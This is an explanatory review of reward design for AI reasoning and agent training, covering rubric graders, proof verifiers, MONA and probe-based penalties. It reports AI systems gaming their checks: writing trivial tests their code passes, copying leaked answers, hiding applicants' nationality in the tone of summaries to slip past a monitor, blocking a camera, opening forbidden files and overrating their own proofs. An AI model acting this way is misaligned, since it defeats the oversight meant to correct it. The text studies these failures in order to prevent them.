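The step scores can still help with credit assignment if training credits each step with its own reward and all later ones. In the example, the step scores would contribute 0, −0.5, −1 and 0.5 to the credit of the four steps. The bad step gets the lowest credit, but the sound step before it also loses points because its credit includes the bad step's reward. If training compares only whole solutions, the step scores have no effect, since they add up to zero for every solution.

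Their other method changes the step scores only where they conflict with the answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the best correct solution earns 4 more for its steps, for a total of 5. The method would lower a wrong solution's step total from 8 to just under 5. It would raise a correct solution's step total from 2 to 4, so that this solution also earns 5. The best policy is still one that gives correct answers. But a wrong solution can score only slightly below a correct one, and training that compares solutions within a group would then treat the two almost alike.

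Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions in many subjects, with each step labeled 1 or −1. For each question, they added each solution's step labels to a reward for a correct answer and checked which solutions had the highest total.

| Reward | Correct solutions not ranked top (percent of all solutions) | Wrong solutions ranked top (percent) |
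|---|---|---|
| Original step labels | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| Delta | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Either of the new methods | 0 | 0 |

The 44.8 percent is less serious than it sounds because it includes every correct solution that scored below a longer correct one, which is a bias towards length but not a preference for wrong answers. The 3.2 percent of solutions that were wrong and still ranked top are a more serious problem.

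Delta, the repair by Gao and colleagues, caps the step total at the first step's score. With these labels, a correct answer with a good first step earns 2 points under Delta, and a wrong answer earns at most 1. A wrong solution can therefore rank first only if no recorded solution to that question has both a correct answer and a good first step. Delta appears to make this problem worse, but many of the 13.5 percent may come from questions that no recorded solution answered correctly.

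The zeros confirm the algebra on recorded solutions. Forbes and colleagues report no training run, so we still don't know how well a solver learns from either reward.

### When the shortcut reaches the right answer

All these methods use the final answer as a check on the step scores. This check protects against fluent solutions with wrong answers, but it can't detect a successful shortcut, which gives the right answer.

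Suppose the solver copies the answer from a leaked key. In the earlier progress example, the prover's chance jumps from 0.40 to 1.00, so the copied line receives 0.60 in one step, as much as all the steps of an honest solution combined. MIG also rewards the copied line, because stating the known answer makes it more likely than any other step could. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can receive credit this way. If CRM's grader judged the copied answer correct, CRM would give it almost the highest possible total, while an honest solution with five steps rated at 97 percent each would lose 0.15 points. Like potential-based bonuses, the methods of Forbes and colleagues leave a winning shortcut in place.

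Centring is a partial exception, because correct solutions keep their process scores. A copied answer with a low process score would get less reinforcement than a well-reasoned one. An idealised version of this idea pays for steps only when the final answer is correct, so that a wrong solution earns nothing. With the earlier notation and no extra cost for effort, honest work then averages q_h(B + S) and a shortcut without steps averages q_s B. Honest work pays better when:

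S > (q_s/q_h − 1)B

With the usual figures (B = 10, q_s = 0.9, q_h = 0.5), the step total S has to exceed 8, compared with 4 when steps are rewarded regardless of the answer. If honest work succeeds only one time in ten, S has to exceed 80 when step rewards depend on the answer and 8 when they don't. Making step rewards depend on the answer ensures that no wrong solution outranks a right one, but deterring shortcuts then takes much larger step rewards on hard problems, where the incentive to take shortcuts is strongest.

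Making step rewards depend on the final answer also requires a better grader. Honest work can earn more reward than a shortcut only if g/f, the ratio of the grader's credit rates for honest and faked steps, is greater than q_s/q_h, which is 1.8 here. The weak grader from the earlier table has a ratio of only 1.33, so no total step reward would be large enough. With the same grader, a total above 20 was enough when step rewards didn't depend on the answer.

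A model that answers questions about pictures can sometimes guess correctly from the question alone, and Wang and colleagues targeted this known shortcut more directly. After the model has written its reasoning, they measure the log-likelihood it assigns to the known answer with the real picture and with a blank one. They multiply both the step reward and the answer reward by a factor that depends on the difference. If the answer is equally likely without the picture, the solution receives only 38 percent of its reward. If the answer's log-likelihood is 1 higher with the picture, the solution receives 99 percent.

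Adding this factor raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four visual benchmarks from 56.1 to 59.0 percent, again in single runs. Accuracy rose from 33.6 to 39.4 percent on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and fell slightly on a set of chart questions. Accuracy doesn't show how often the model had been guessing, and a model can depend on a picture without reading it correctly. Still, the factor lowers the reward for a correct answer that the model could have guessed, which none of these methods' step rewards does by itself. The factor works because its designers knew which shortcut to look for and could test for it by removing the picture.

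## Right answers with missing reasoning

Even without a leaked answer key, a mathematics model may take a shortcut by recalling the answer or guessing it. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. Some contain a "miracle step", an abrupt jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. In an example from the group's grading instructions, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then gives the correct answer, x = 73, in the next step.

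A longer example involves two unknown functions, f and g. After two failed attempts, the model suddenly wrote f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, the right answer. It checked only the case n = 1 and declared the solution valid for every n. It then miscalculated f²(n), which here means f(f(n)), as n² instead of n, but the error didn't affect the answer.

### Counting the flawed solutions

Yuan and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on final answers alone. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from the AIME2024, AMC2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from Google, proposed categories of error. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics judged each solution and corrected the categories. The students could use web search and language models, and they discarded problems beyond their expertise.

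| Flaw behind a correct answer | What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divided by x, for example, without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Used an invalid method that happened to give the right number | 22 |
| Miracle step | Jumped to a correct result without deriving it | 21 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tested a few cases and claimed a general rule | 21 |
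| Unverified assumption | Assumed, for example, that a triangle was equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Made a mistake that didn't affect the answer | 15 |

These add up to 131 cases, although another tally in the paper gives 152 flawed solutions among the model's 403 correct answers. By either count, at least about a third of the correct answers had faulty reasoning, a problem that Uesato and colleagues had already measured on grade-school mathematics. A miracle step is more serious than a forgotten check on x, because it leaves out the part that the problem was meant to test, whereas the rest of a solution with a forgotten check is sound.

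Stronger models made similar mistakes. The researchers picked 32 problems that the small model had solved only with faulty reasoning and gave them to four leading models of September 2025. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The selection favours problems that a model can answer correctly without sound reasoning, so these rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general.

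### Did the model remember the answers?

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model had seen some of the answers before and could recall them without being able to derive them. To test this, they made it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates for each problem. The candidates included the correct answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83 percent of the cases with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other flaws.

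The difference fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it. If the comparison used the 21 miracle steps in the table, about four fewer hits would have erased the difference. Many competition answers are also small whole numbers, so 64 guesses will often include the right one by luck. The researchers describe the link as a correlation because they don't have full records of the model's training data. Whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it matters little for reward design, though, because an answer check rewards both.

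### The Rubric Reward Model

Their remedy is a grader called the Rubric Reward Model (RRM), which scores a whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. They built it in three stages.

First, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. Its instructions included a sample rubric for proving that four points form a square, which awards 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for proving the necessary properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion and justifying it. A student who proves only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could still be a rhombus. Each rubric must also require explicit links between steps, so that a miracle step loses points. To avoid problems that were too hard for Gemini, the researchers dropped those where its answer disagreed with the reference answer, leaving about 9,000 of 10,000.

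Next, Gemini used the rubrics to mark its own solutions and the small model's, giving each a whole number from 0 to 10. A manual check of 1,320 of these marks found 12 too high and 7 too low.

Finally, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the marks. They began with ordinary fine-tuning and continued with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

reward = 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark|/10

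If Gemini gave a solution 4 and the grader predicted 7, the grader earned 0.7.

The RRM was better at spotting flawed solutions than the PRM the group tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the PRM. But 17.6 percent of the solutions that got full marks from the RRM still had faulty reasoning.

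In the main experiment, the researchers trained the solver using the RRM's mark, divided by 10, in place of the answer check, so a correct answer counted only through the rubric. In the rubric for the square, a bare conclusion could earn at most 3 of the 10 points. The researchers also tried a reward that was three quarters rubric mark and one quarter answer check.

### Fewer miracles, more small slips

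To compare the two solvers, the researchers measured how many problems each could solve at least once in a given number of attempts. The standard measure requires only a correct answer, while the verified measure also requires Gemini to accept the reasoning. These are the results on AIME2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem:

| Training reward | Correct answer (percent) | Correct answer and accepted reasoning (percent) |
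|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Rubric mark | 83.9 | 62.6 |

On MATH500, AMC2023 and OlympiadBench, the solver trained on rubric marks also scored higher on both measures at every number of attempts, with a smaller gap between the two. The paper plots these results as curves rather than listing the numbers. Tests on the full versions of MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and with an 8-billion-parameter model, showed the same trends.

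On AIME2024's 30 problems, the verified gain is about 11 problems. With so many attempts at each problem, even a few mistakes by the judge can matter. In the human check, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 flawed solutions, or 3 percent. If a model produced 50 flawed solutions with the right answer to one problem, and the judge's errors were independent, Gemini would have a 78 percent chance of accepting at least one. These errors probably don't explain the gain, because 8 of the 9 favoured the solver trained on answers alone.

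Miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The new solver wrote longer solutions and checked its work more often, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. In one case, it solved a problem correctly and then miscalculated a point while verifying the answer.

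These counts make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given a perfect rubric mark. Yuan and colleagues explain that the rubric reward could never have corrected those. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks that trained the grader, and judged the results, so the solver may partly have learned to produce what Gemini marks highly.

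The human annotations are therefore a useful second measure, and they suggest a smaller improvement. The annotators accepted the reasoning behind 304 correct answers from the solver trained on rubric marks, up from 251 for the one trained on answers. They rejected almost the same number from each (153 and 152), so the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell only from 38 to 33 percent. Rubric training made the model solve more problems properly, and it may also have replaced serious flaws with minor ones.

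### DeepSeekMath-V2: training on a verifier's judgement

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and a proof often has no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when it trained R1 to reason, but it used one for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model that writes proofs in ordinary language.

The researchers first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. The verifier has no reference solution. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

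This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaws it listed. The researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so inventing flaws lowered the reward. The meta-verifier's average mark for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement is less certain than these marks suggest, because the meta-verifier both helped train the verifier and measured the result. The researchers also instructed the meta-verifier to accept any report that finds no flaws, even if the proof is obviously wrong. Only the comparison with the mathematicians' scores penalises the verifier for missing a flaw.

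The proof writer then learned from the verifier's scores. When the researchers asked an early version to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They responded by rewarding honest self-assessment. The model had to write a proof, review it and score it, and its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's score is to the verifier's and on whether the flaws it reports are real. The table assumes full marks for reporting real flaws.

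| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that admits its proof failed earns a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the failed proof succeeded earns nothing. A partly correct proof always earns at least 0.38, so the model can't do better by giving up and admitting failure. It earns the most by finding and repairing the flaws before submitting the proof.

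As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to detect. The researchers kept retraining the verifier on the new proofs. They labelled each proof by running the verifier on it many times and using the meta-verifier to confirm any reported flaws. In the last two rounds, this method replaced human labelling entirely. The RRM, by contrast, stayed fixed while its solver trained, which Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation.

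For the competition tests, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 reviews of each proof. The model revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians marked the final versions.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3 percent |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8 percent |
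| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The results show that a model trained with a learned verifier can write proofs that experts accept, but it's unclear how much of the success came from the reward, because the model also used a lot of computing power at test time and the researchers report no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on final answers.

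### One mark for the whole derivation

Like the proposal, both methods aim to penalize missing work. The sample rubric also resembles the size rule, since it gives 7 points for the work and at most 3 for the conclusion. But the learner receives a single mark with a fixed maximum. The points depend on what a solution has to establish, not on how many steps the model writes, so filler of the kind that earned 146 points in the experiment by Gao and colleagues earns nothing if the solution is marked correctly.

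Suppose S = 7 and B = 3, with the usual success rates of 0.9 for the shortcut and 0.5 for honest work. The shortcut then earns an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 more points for its answers. To offset this, the grader has to credit honest work more often than faked work by 1.2/7, or about 17 percentage points. If a separate answer check were worth 10 points instead, the shortcut's lead would be 4 points and the grader would need a margin of about 57 percentage points. Lowering the reward for the answer therefore lets a less accurate grader offset the shortcut's advantage.

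DeepSeekMath-V2 goes further by having no separate reward for a conclusion. A proof with four good steps and one critical gap gets 0 for the proof, whereas five step rewards of 3 points each would still give it 12 of 15 points. The verifier also counts a missing step as a flaw, so leaving steps out lowers the solver's score, which it did not do in PURE. The remaining shortcut is to write a false proof that the verifier accepts.

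A single reward for a whole solution treats all its steps alike, so training can't fully distinguish the right steps from the wrong ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another language model to judge 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

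They also found that a model can exploit a whole-solution rubric. After training on one, their model used an average of 25.4 self-correcting phrases per solution on AIME 2025 problems, up from 0.9. Under a broader definition of looping that included repeated headings and paragraphs, 48.1 percent of its solutions looped, compared with 56.8 percent before training. The rubric therefore seems to have changed the kind of repetition more than the amount.

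Xie and colleagues instead assigned each rubric item to the step it concerned and compared that step with the same-numbered step in other attempts. They kept a separate reward for the answer. Looping fell to 26.5 percent, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 69.0 to 72.5 percent. A step that fools the judge still earns a better score, so their claim that the design removes the incentive to game the rubric is too strong. Without the comparison between attempts, training collapsed and the model wrote everything as a single step.

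### Short solutions and unusual methods

A missing step may be one that an expert would leave out as obvious or one that the model couldn't do, and a grader who sees only the text can't always tell which. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier penalises the omission either way. Omitted details reduce the proof score to 0.5, and a proof that cites a result from a paper must also prove that result. The model is told to write solutions that are "exceptionally comprehensive", so training will favour a long proof over an equally valid short one.

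In the human check, Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators had accepted, or 17 percent, which suggests how often strict marking goes wrong. Yuan and colleagues say that Gemini makes very few false accusations, but about a quarter of its rejections were mistaken by the annotators' standard. The annotators sometimes couldn't assess o4-mini's reasoning because it was so terse, and the researchers think this may have raised o4-mini's error rate.

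Whole-solution marking still penalizes a faster route less than the proposal does, because the proposal withholds the reward for every skipped step. Under whole-solution marking, a model can usually recover the lost marks by writing out why the short method works. The main drawback for the designer is longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues concede that not all the extra text their solver produced was useful.

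A rubric can also penalise a valid method that its writer didn't think of. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues told Gemini to write rubrics that suit every correct method, with no separate criteria for particular ones. In the square problem, a student can work with sides and angles or with diagonals. The instruction is sensible, but their check of 1,320 marks tested whether Gemini had applied its rubrics correctly, not whether the rubrics were fair to unusual solutions. They acknowledge that their fixed grader may undervalue new but valid reasoning.

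Xie and colleagues took a greater risk, because most of their rubric items check for key steps from "the standard solution path". However, they drew these items from several solutions and allowed optional bonus points for especially elegant reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 largely avoids the problem because its verifier applies the same general standards to every proof, without a model solution for comparison.

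### When the derivation comes after the answer

Even a flawless derivation may not show how the model found its answer, because the model could have recalled the answer first and then constructed an argument for it. Yuan and colleagues explain miracle steps as failed attempts to justify a remembered answer. A grader that penalises these failures rewards a model both for recalling less and for justifying recalled answers better. The drop from 175 miracle steps to 50 is consistent with either change.

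Repeating the direct-answer test on the solver trained with rubrics could help separate the two explanations. If that solver did just as well at naming answers without working, it probably kept its access to the answers and learned to write better justifications. New problems would be a stronger test, because the model couldn't have memorised their answers. The competition results for DeepSeekMath-V2 don't fully provide such a test, because all three contests took place before the paper appeared and their solutions were public.

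A designer who only needs correct proofs can accept a justification written after the answer. A proof is valid even if its author already knew the result, and mathematicians often guess a result before proving it. But if the written reasoning is supposed to show why a model reached a decision, a convincing reconstruction could hide the real reason. A grader that reads only the text can't detect this, which is partly why researchers study rewards based on a model's internal activity.

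## Agents with a chance to cheat: stepwise approval and internal signals

A model writing a proof only produces text, but an agent also opens files, runs programs and sends messages. Some of these actions can change the score its later work receives, such as writing the tests for its own code or blocking a sensor that the reward depends on. So a step grader has to judge actions whose purpose may not be clear until later.

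### Judging a step before its result

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, gives an early safety argument for process supervision. It contrasts systems that learn from final results with systems in which people break the task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. For example, an AI business adviser that learned from returns would come to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. It could instead learn from decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance.

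Ought worries that no measure of results fully separates what is good from what only seems good. If a capable system can raise its score more easily by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work, it will eventually do so. Process supervision would avoid this because people would trust each part of the system for reasons they understand rather than because of its score.

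Even when steps are readable, a model may do a lot of unseen computation before it writes one, and a sensible-looking plan may serve another purpose. A narrower argument for stepwise approval is that training on a person's judgement of each proposal doesn't reinforce an action for the power it later brings. Suppose an agent proposes to ask for administrator access to a server, and training uses only a person's judgement of that proposal. If the access later lets the agent change its own test results, the higher scores don't count in favour of having asked for it. The agent may still learn to make proposals look better than they are.

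### Step rewards that pay for preparation

The proposal to make S larger than B lacks this protection. Summing the step rewards credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an early action that makes later rewards easier to collect gets credit for those rewards.

Suppose a coding task has five steps and a final reward of 10 points, and the first step is to write the tests that will check everything else. The agent earns each later reward six times in ten if the tests are demanding, and every time if they are easy. The grader can't tell the two kinds of test apart and gives both the full step reward.

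| Points per step | S | Credit for demanding tests | Credit for easy tests | Lead of easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 16.2 | 25 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 30 | 26.4 | 40 | 13.6 |
| 12 | 60 | 46.8 | 70 | 23.2 |

In the first row, demanding tests earn 3 points plus 60 percent of the remaining 22. Raising the step rewards makes the problem worse, because easy tests unlock four of the five step rewards. The grader could give a bonus for demanding tests if it learned to recognise them, but in the first row the bonus would have to exceed 8.8 points, almost three times the step reward.

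If training instead credited the choice of tests with only that step's reward, easy and demanding tests would both earn 3 points. The agent would gain nothing by making the tests easy, and even a small bonus for demanding tests would make them the better choice. Uesato and colleagues had suggested this protection against tampering.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For the action at time t, ordinary training maximises the expected value of:

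rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA maximises:

rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and Aₜ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training ignores later rewards, as if γ were zero, so any incentive to plan ahead has to come from the overseer. The agent can still learn long strategies, but only ones whose individual steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

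MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions to cheat. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then write code that passes only those tests. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single action. In their coding task, an agent could still check for the inputs used in the tests and hard-code the expected outputs. It could also mislead the overseer about the value of its action.

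Because the final reward trains only the last action, it and the step rewards no longer influence the same decision, so there is no longer a reason to compare S and B.

### Ten copies of one test

In the first of two language-model experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program was then scored from 0 to 1 on the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

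Ten runs used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA, with the same rewards. The only difference was whether the program's reward also counted towards the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had written.

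The test reward had a weight of only 0.1 relative to the program reward, so this design didn't satisfy the size rule. A larger weight would probably not have helped, because the repeated test was valid and correct, so it deserved full marks from a grader that ignored coverage.

MONA's reward didn't favour thorough tests either. The MONA agent probably wrote better ones because the model already tended to do so before training, and training gave it no incentive to change. A model that initially tended to write weak tests might have continued to do so too.

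### Nationality hidden in the tone

In the second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only its own summary. A separate model read the summary and subtracted up to 1 point for any reference to nationality. A decision that matched the recorded answer earned 1 point, and any other decision lost 1.

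Farquhar and colleagues created applications in which nationality predicted the recorded answer perfectly, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that used it could average 1.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality affected its decisions. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the same teacher was English, the summary contained a warning that the expenses left very little disposable income.

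The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The reward for its summary did not depend on the decision that followed, so the agent gained nothing by hiding information in the summary.

A bigger penalty would have done little to stop the ordinary agent. The average penalty was below 0.002 points, so even one a hundred times larger would have subtracted less than 0.2 points, while nationality was worth up to 0.6.

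The experiment shows that rewarding decisions can produce a hidden code, but it doesn't show that penalising the model for mentioning nationality caused it. In one version, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone instead of mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model was already inclined to avoid the subject before training.

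### What the overseer has to foresee

Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, then using that decision as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because a favourable or unfavourable tone influenced the frozen copy too. Short-sighted training did not prevent this when the approval carried information about the outcome.

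Math-Shepherd's labels and the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues can't serve as approval in MONA, because both depend on whether the solution goes on to succeed. A step that sets up a successful trick would get a high score.

The approval doesn't have to be very accurate. The graders in both language-model experiments judged only a narrow part of what made a first step useful. To vary the quality of the approval more systematically, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice.

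With accurate approval, MONA learned to push in one box and stop. Agents that took more future rewards into account were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but there was still a planning distance at which it did so without cheating. With no approval, an agent that considered only the next reward often failed the task.

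The accurate approval came from a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted. Nobody would have that policy in a real task, so the experiment shows how errors in approval affect the agent but not how large a real overseer's errors would be.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer should usually predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. This is less restrictive than asking whether the overseer could finish the task from there. The overseer could also consult experts or a prediction market. But traders who expected a hidden code to raise the agent's score might bet accordingly, and the overseer would then approve the code without knowing it was there.

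MONA offers no protection if one action covers an entire project, because the agent can carry out a complicated trick within that action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

### The cost of short-sighted training

MONA keeps agents from learning good strategies as well as bad ones if the overseer doesn't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rejected it.

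An agent trained with MONA can still do better than the person it learns from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to receive after that action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It improves on the expert by choosing the best next action each time. The guarantee applies to measured reward, so if part of the expert's future reward comes from a successful trick, actions that lead to the trick will get higher approval.

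In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They considered the risks still limited and recommended more monitoring first. The risks have since become more concrete. In November 2026, Booth reported in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that AI models trying to maximise test scores had hacked a multibillion-dollar company and filed a fabricated homicide tip with the police. Whether MONA would have prevented those incidents depends on whether an overseer would have approved the individual actions and whether the loss of performance would have been acceptable.

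### Penalising a shortcut from inside the model

If a designer knows which shortcut to expect, it may be simpler to penalise it than to reward every honest step. Suppose a detector flags cheating attempts at rate d and honest attempts at rate e, and each flag costs P points. With the earlier success rates, honest work pays better when:

(d − e)P > (q_s − q_h)B + c

With B = 10, d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 5 points to deter a shortcut that earns 4 points more than honest work. The penalty also works when the agent completes all the steps and cheats only at the end, which step rewards can't prevent, whatever their total. A legitimate faster method keeps its full reward unless the detector mistakes it for cheating.

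Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) work at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the insides of AI models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they used a probe to detect a model's forbidden actions. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the model. They trained it on examples of permitted and forbidden actions, so that a high score indicates a forbidden one.

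They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Its instructions gave only a range containing the target and told it not to open another file, which stated the target exactly. A correct solution earned 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth, while failure earned nothing.

For each run at a puzzle, the researchers took the highest probe score at any point and compared it with the scores of the other runs in a group of 32:

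new reward = reward − 0.4 × (probe score − group average)/group spread

A run whose probe score was two spreads above average could therefore lose 0.8 points, and one below average gained a little. Using the highest score kept a model from diluting one forbidden action with many harmless ones.

The penalty weakened as the rewards in a group became more similar and disappeared when they were equal. So if all 32 runs had opened the file and solved the puzzle immediately, training would not have discouraged them. The penalty probably worked because it began while most runs were still honest.

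The researchers then tested the trained models on 512 fairly easy chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file that contained the solution. None of the models had trained on chess. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model opened the file and the percentage in which it solved the puzzle without opening the file.

| Training on Countdown | Countdown: opened file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened file | Chess: solved honestly |
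|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15 | – | 30 | 26 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 100 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Penalty from the model's own activity | Near 0 | 96–98 | At most 0.4 | 48–60 |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | Near 0 | 96–98 | At most 0.4 | 71 |

Ordinary training reached a 100 percent cheating rate within ten updates. Penalising a random pattern of activity made no difference, so the effect of penalising the probe's signal depended on what the probe measured.

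The Countdown scores for honest work need some caution, because the target was always the lowest number in the given range and a model could learn this instead of opening the file. Fel and colleagues count such solutions as honest, but a designer who wanted the model to work out the target from legitimate information might call this another shortcut. The chess results are more convincing. The untrained model solved 26 percent of the puzzles honestly and opened the file in 30 percent, so it solved about 37 percent of those in which it left the file closed, and the penalised models exceeded that rate.

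The researchers also tried excluding every run that opened the file from training. This prevented cheating in only one of three repetitions, which may be partly because an excluded run earns no reward but isn't discouraged either. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for reward hacking in coding, also found that penalties worked better than screening out suspicious attempts. With inaccurate detectors, however, penalties did more damage to coding performance.

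Opening a file is easy to detect without a probe, since the computer can record it. Fel and colleagues didn't compare their method with a direct penalty for opening the file, which might have worked equally well. A probe would be more valuable for cheating that leaves no obvious trace, but such cheating is harder to study. In the simple arithmetic experiment described in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the cheating was often crude and obvious. Cleverer forms almost never appeared, so training had no chance to reinforce them.

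According to Booth, Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. The researchers used the largest model in the paper, which has 32 billion parameters, to study excessive agreement with users, not cheating. Booth quotes Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who says the method "could be a breakthrough" and adds that its usefulness will depend on how much effort it takes to find and interpret the right internal patterns. Saphra had commented on the manuscript before publication, according to its acknowledgements.

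### Whether the probe still works after training

Training a model against a probe can change the internal activity the probe measures without changing the model's behaviour. The designer would then see low probe scores while the cheating continued. Fel and colleagues checked for this by giving each trained model recorded runs from the untrained model and testing whether the original probe could still identify the forbidden actions.

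The answer depended on how training used the probe. In the safer versions, the probe's score affected only the reward, so training made high-scoring behaviour less common. In another version, training could also reduce the penalty by directly changing the model's internal activity so that the same text scored lower.

The original probe started at 98 percent accuracy, averaged over permitted and forbidden actions, where guessing would give 50 percent. After 150 updates, its accuracy was still 87 to 90 percent in the safer versions. In the version with direct adjustment, it fell to 57 percent, even though the model had stopped opening the file. A new probe trained on the changed activity reached 97 to 98 percent in every version.

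This suggests that the information had moved rather than disappeared. But training a new probe requires labelled examples of cheating, which a designer may not have for hidden misconduct. The test also used recordings of the untrained model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that a probe would recognise new ways of cheating that a model discovered during training.

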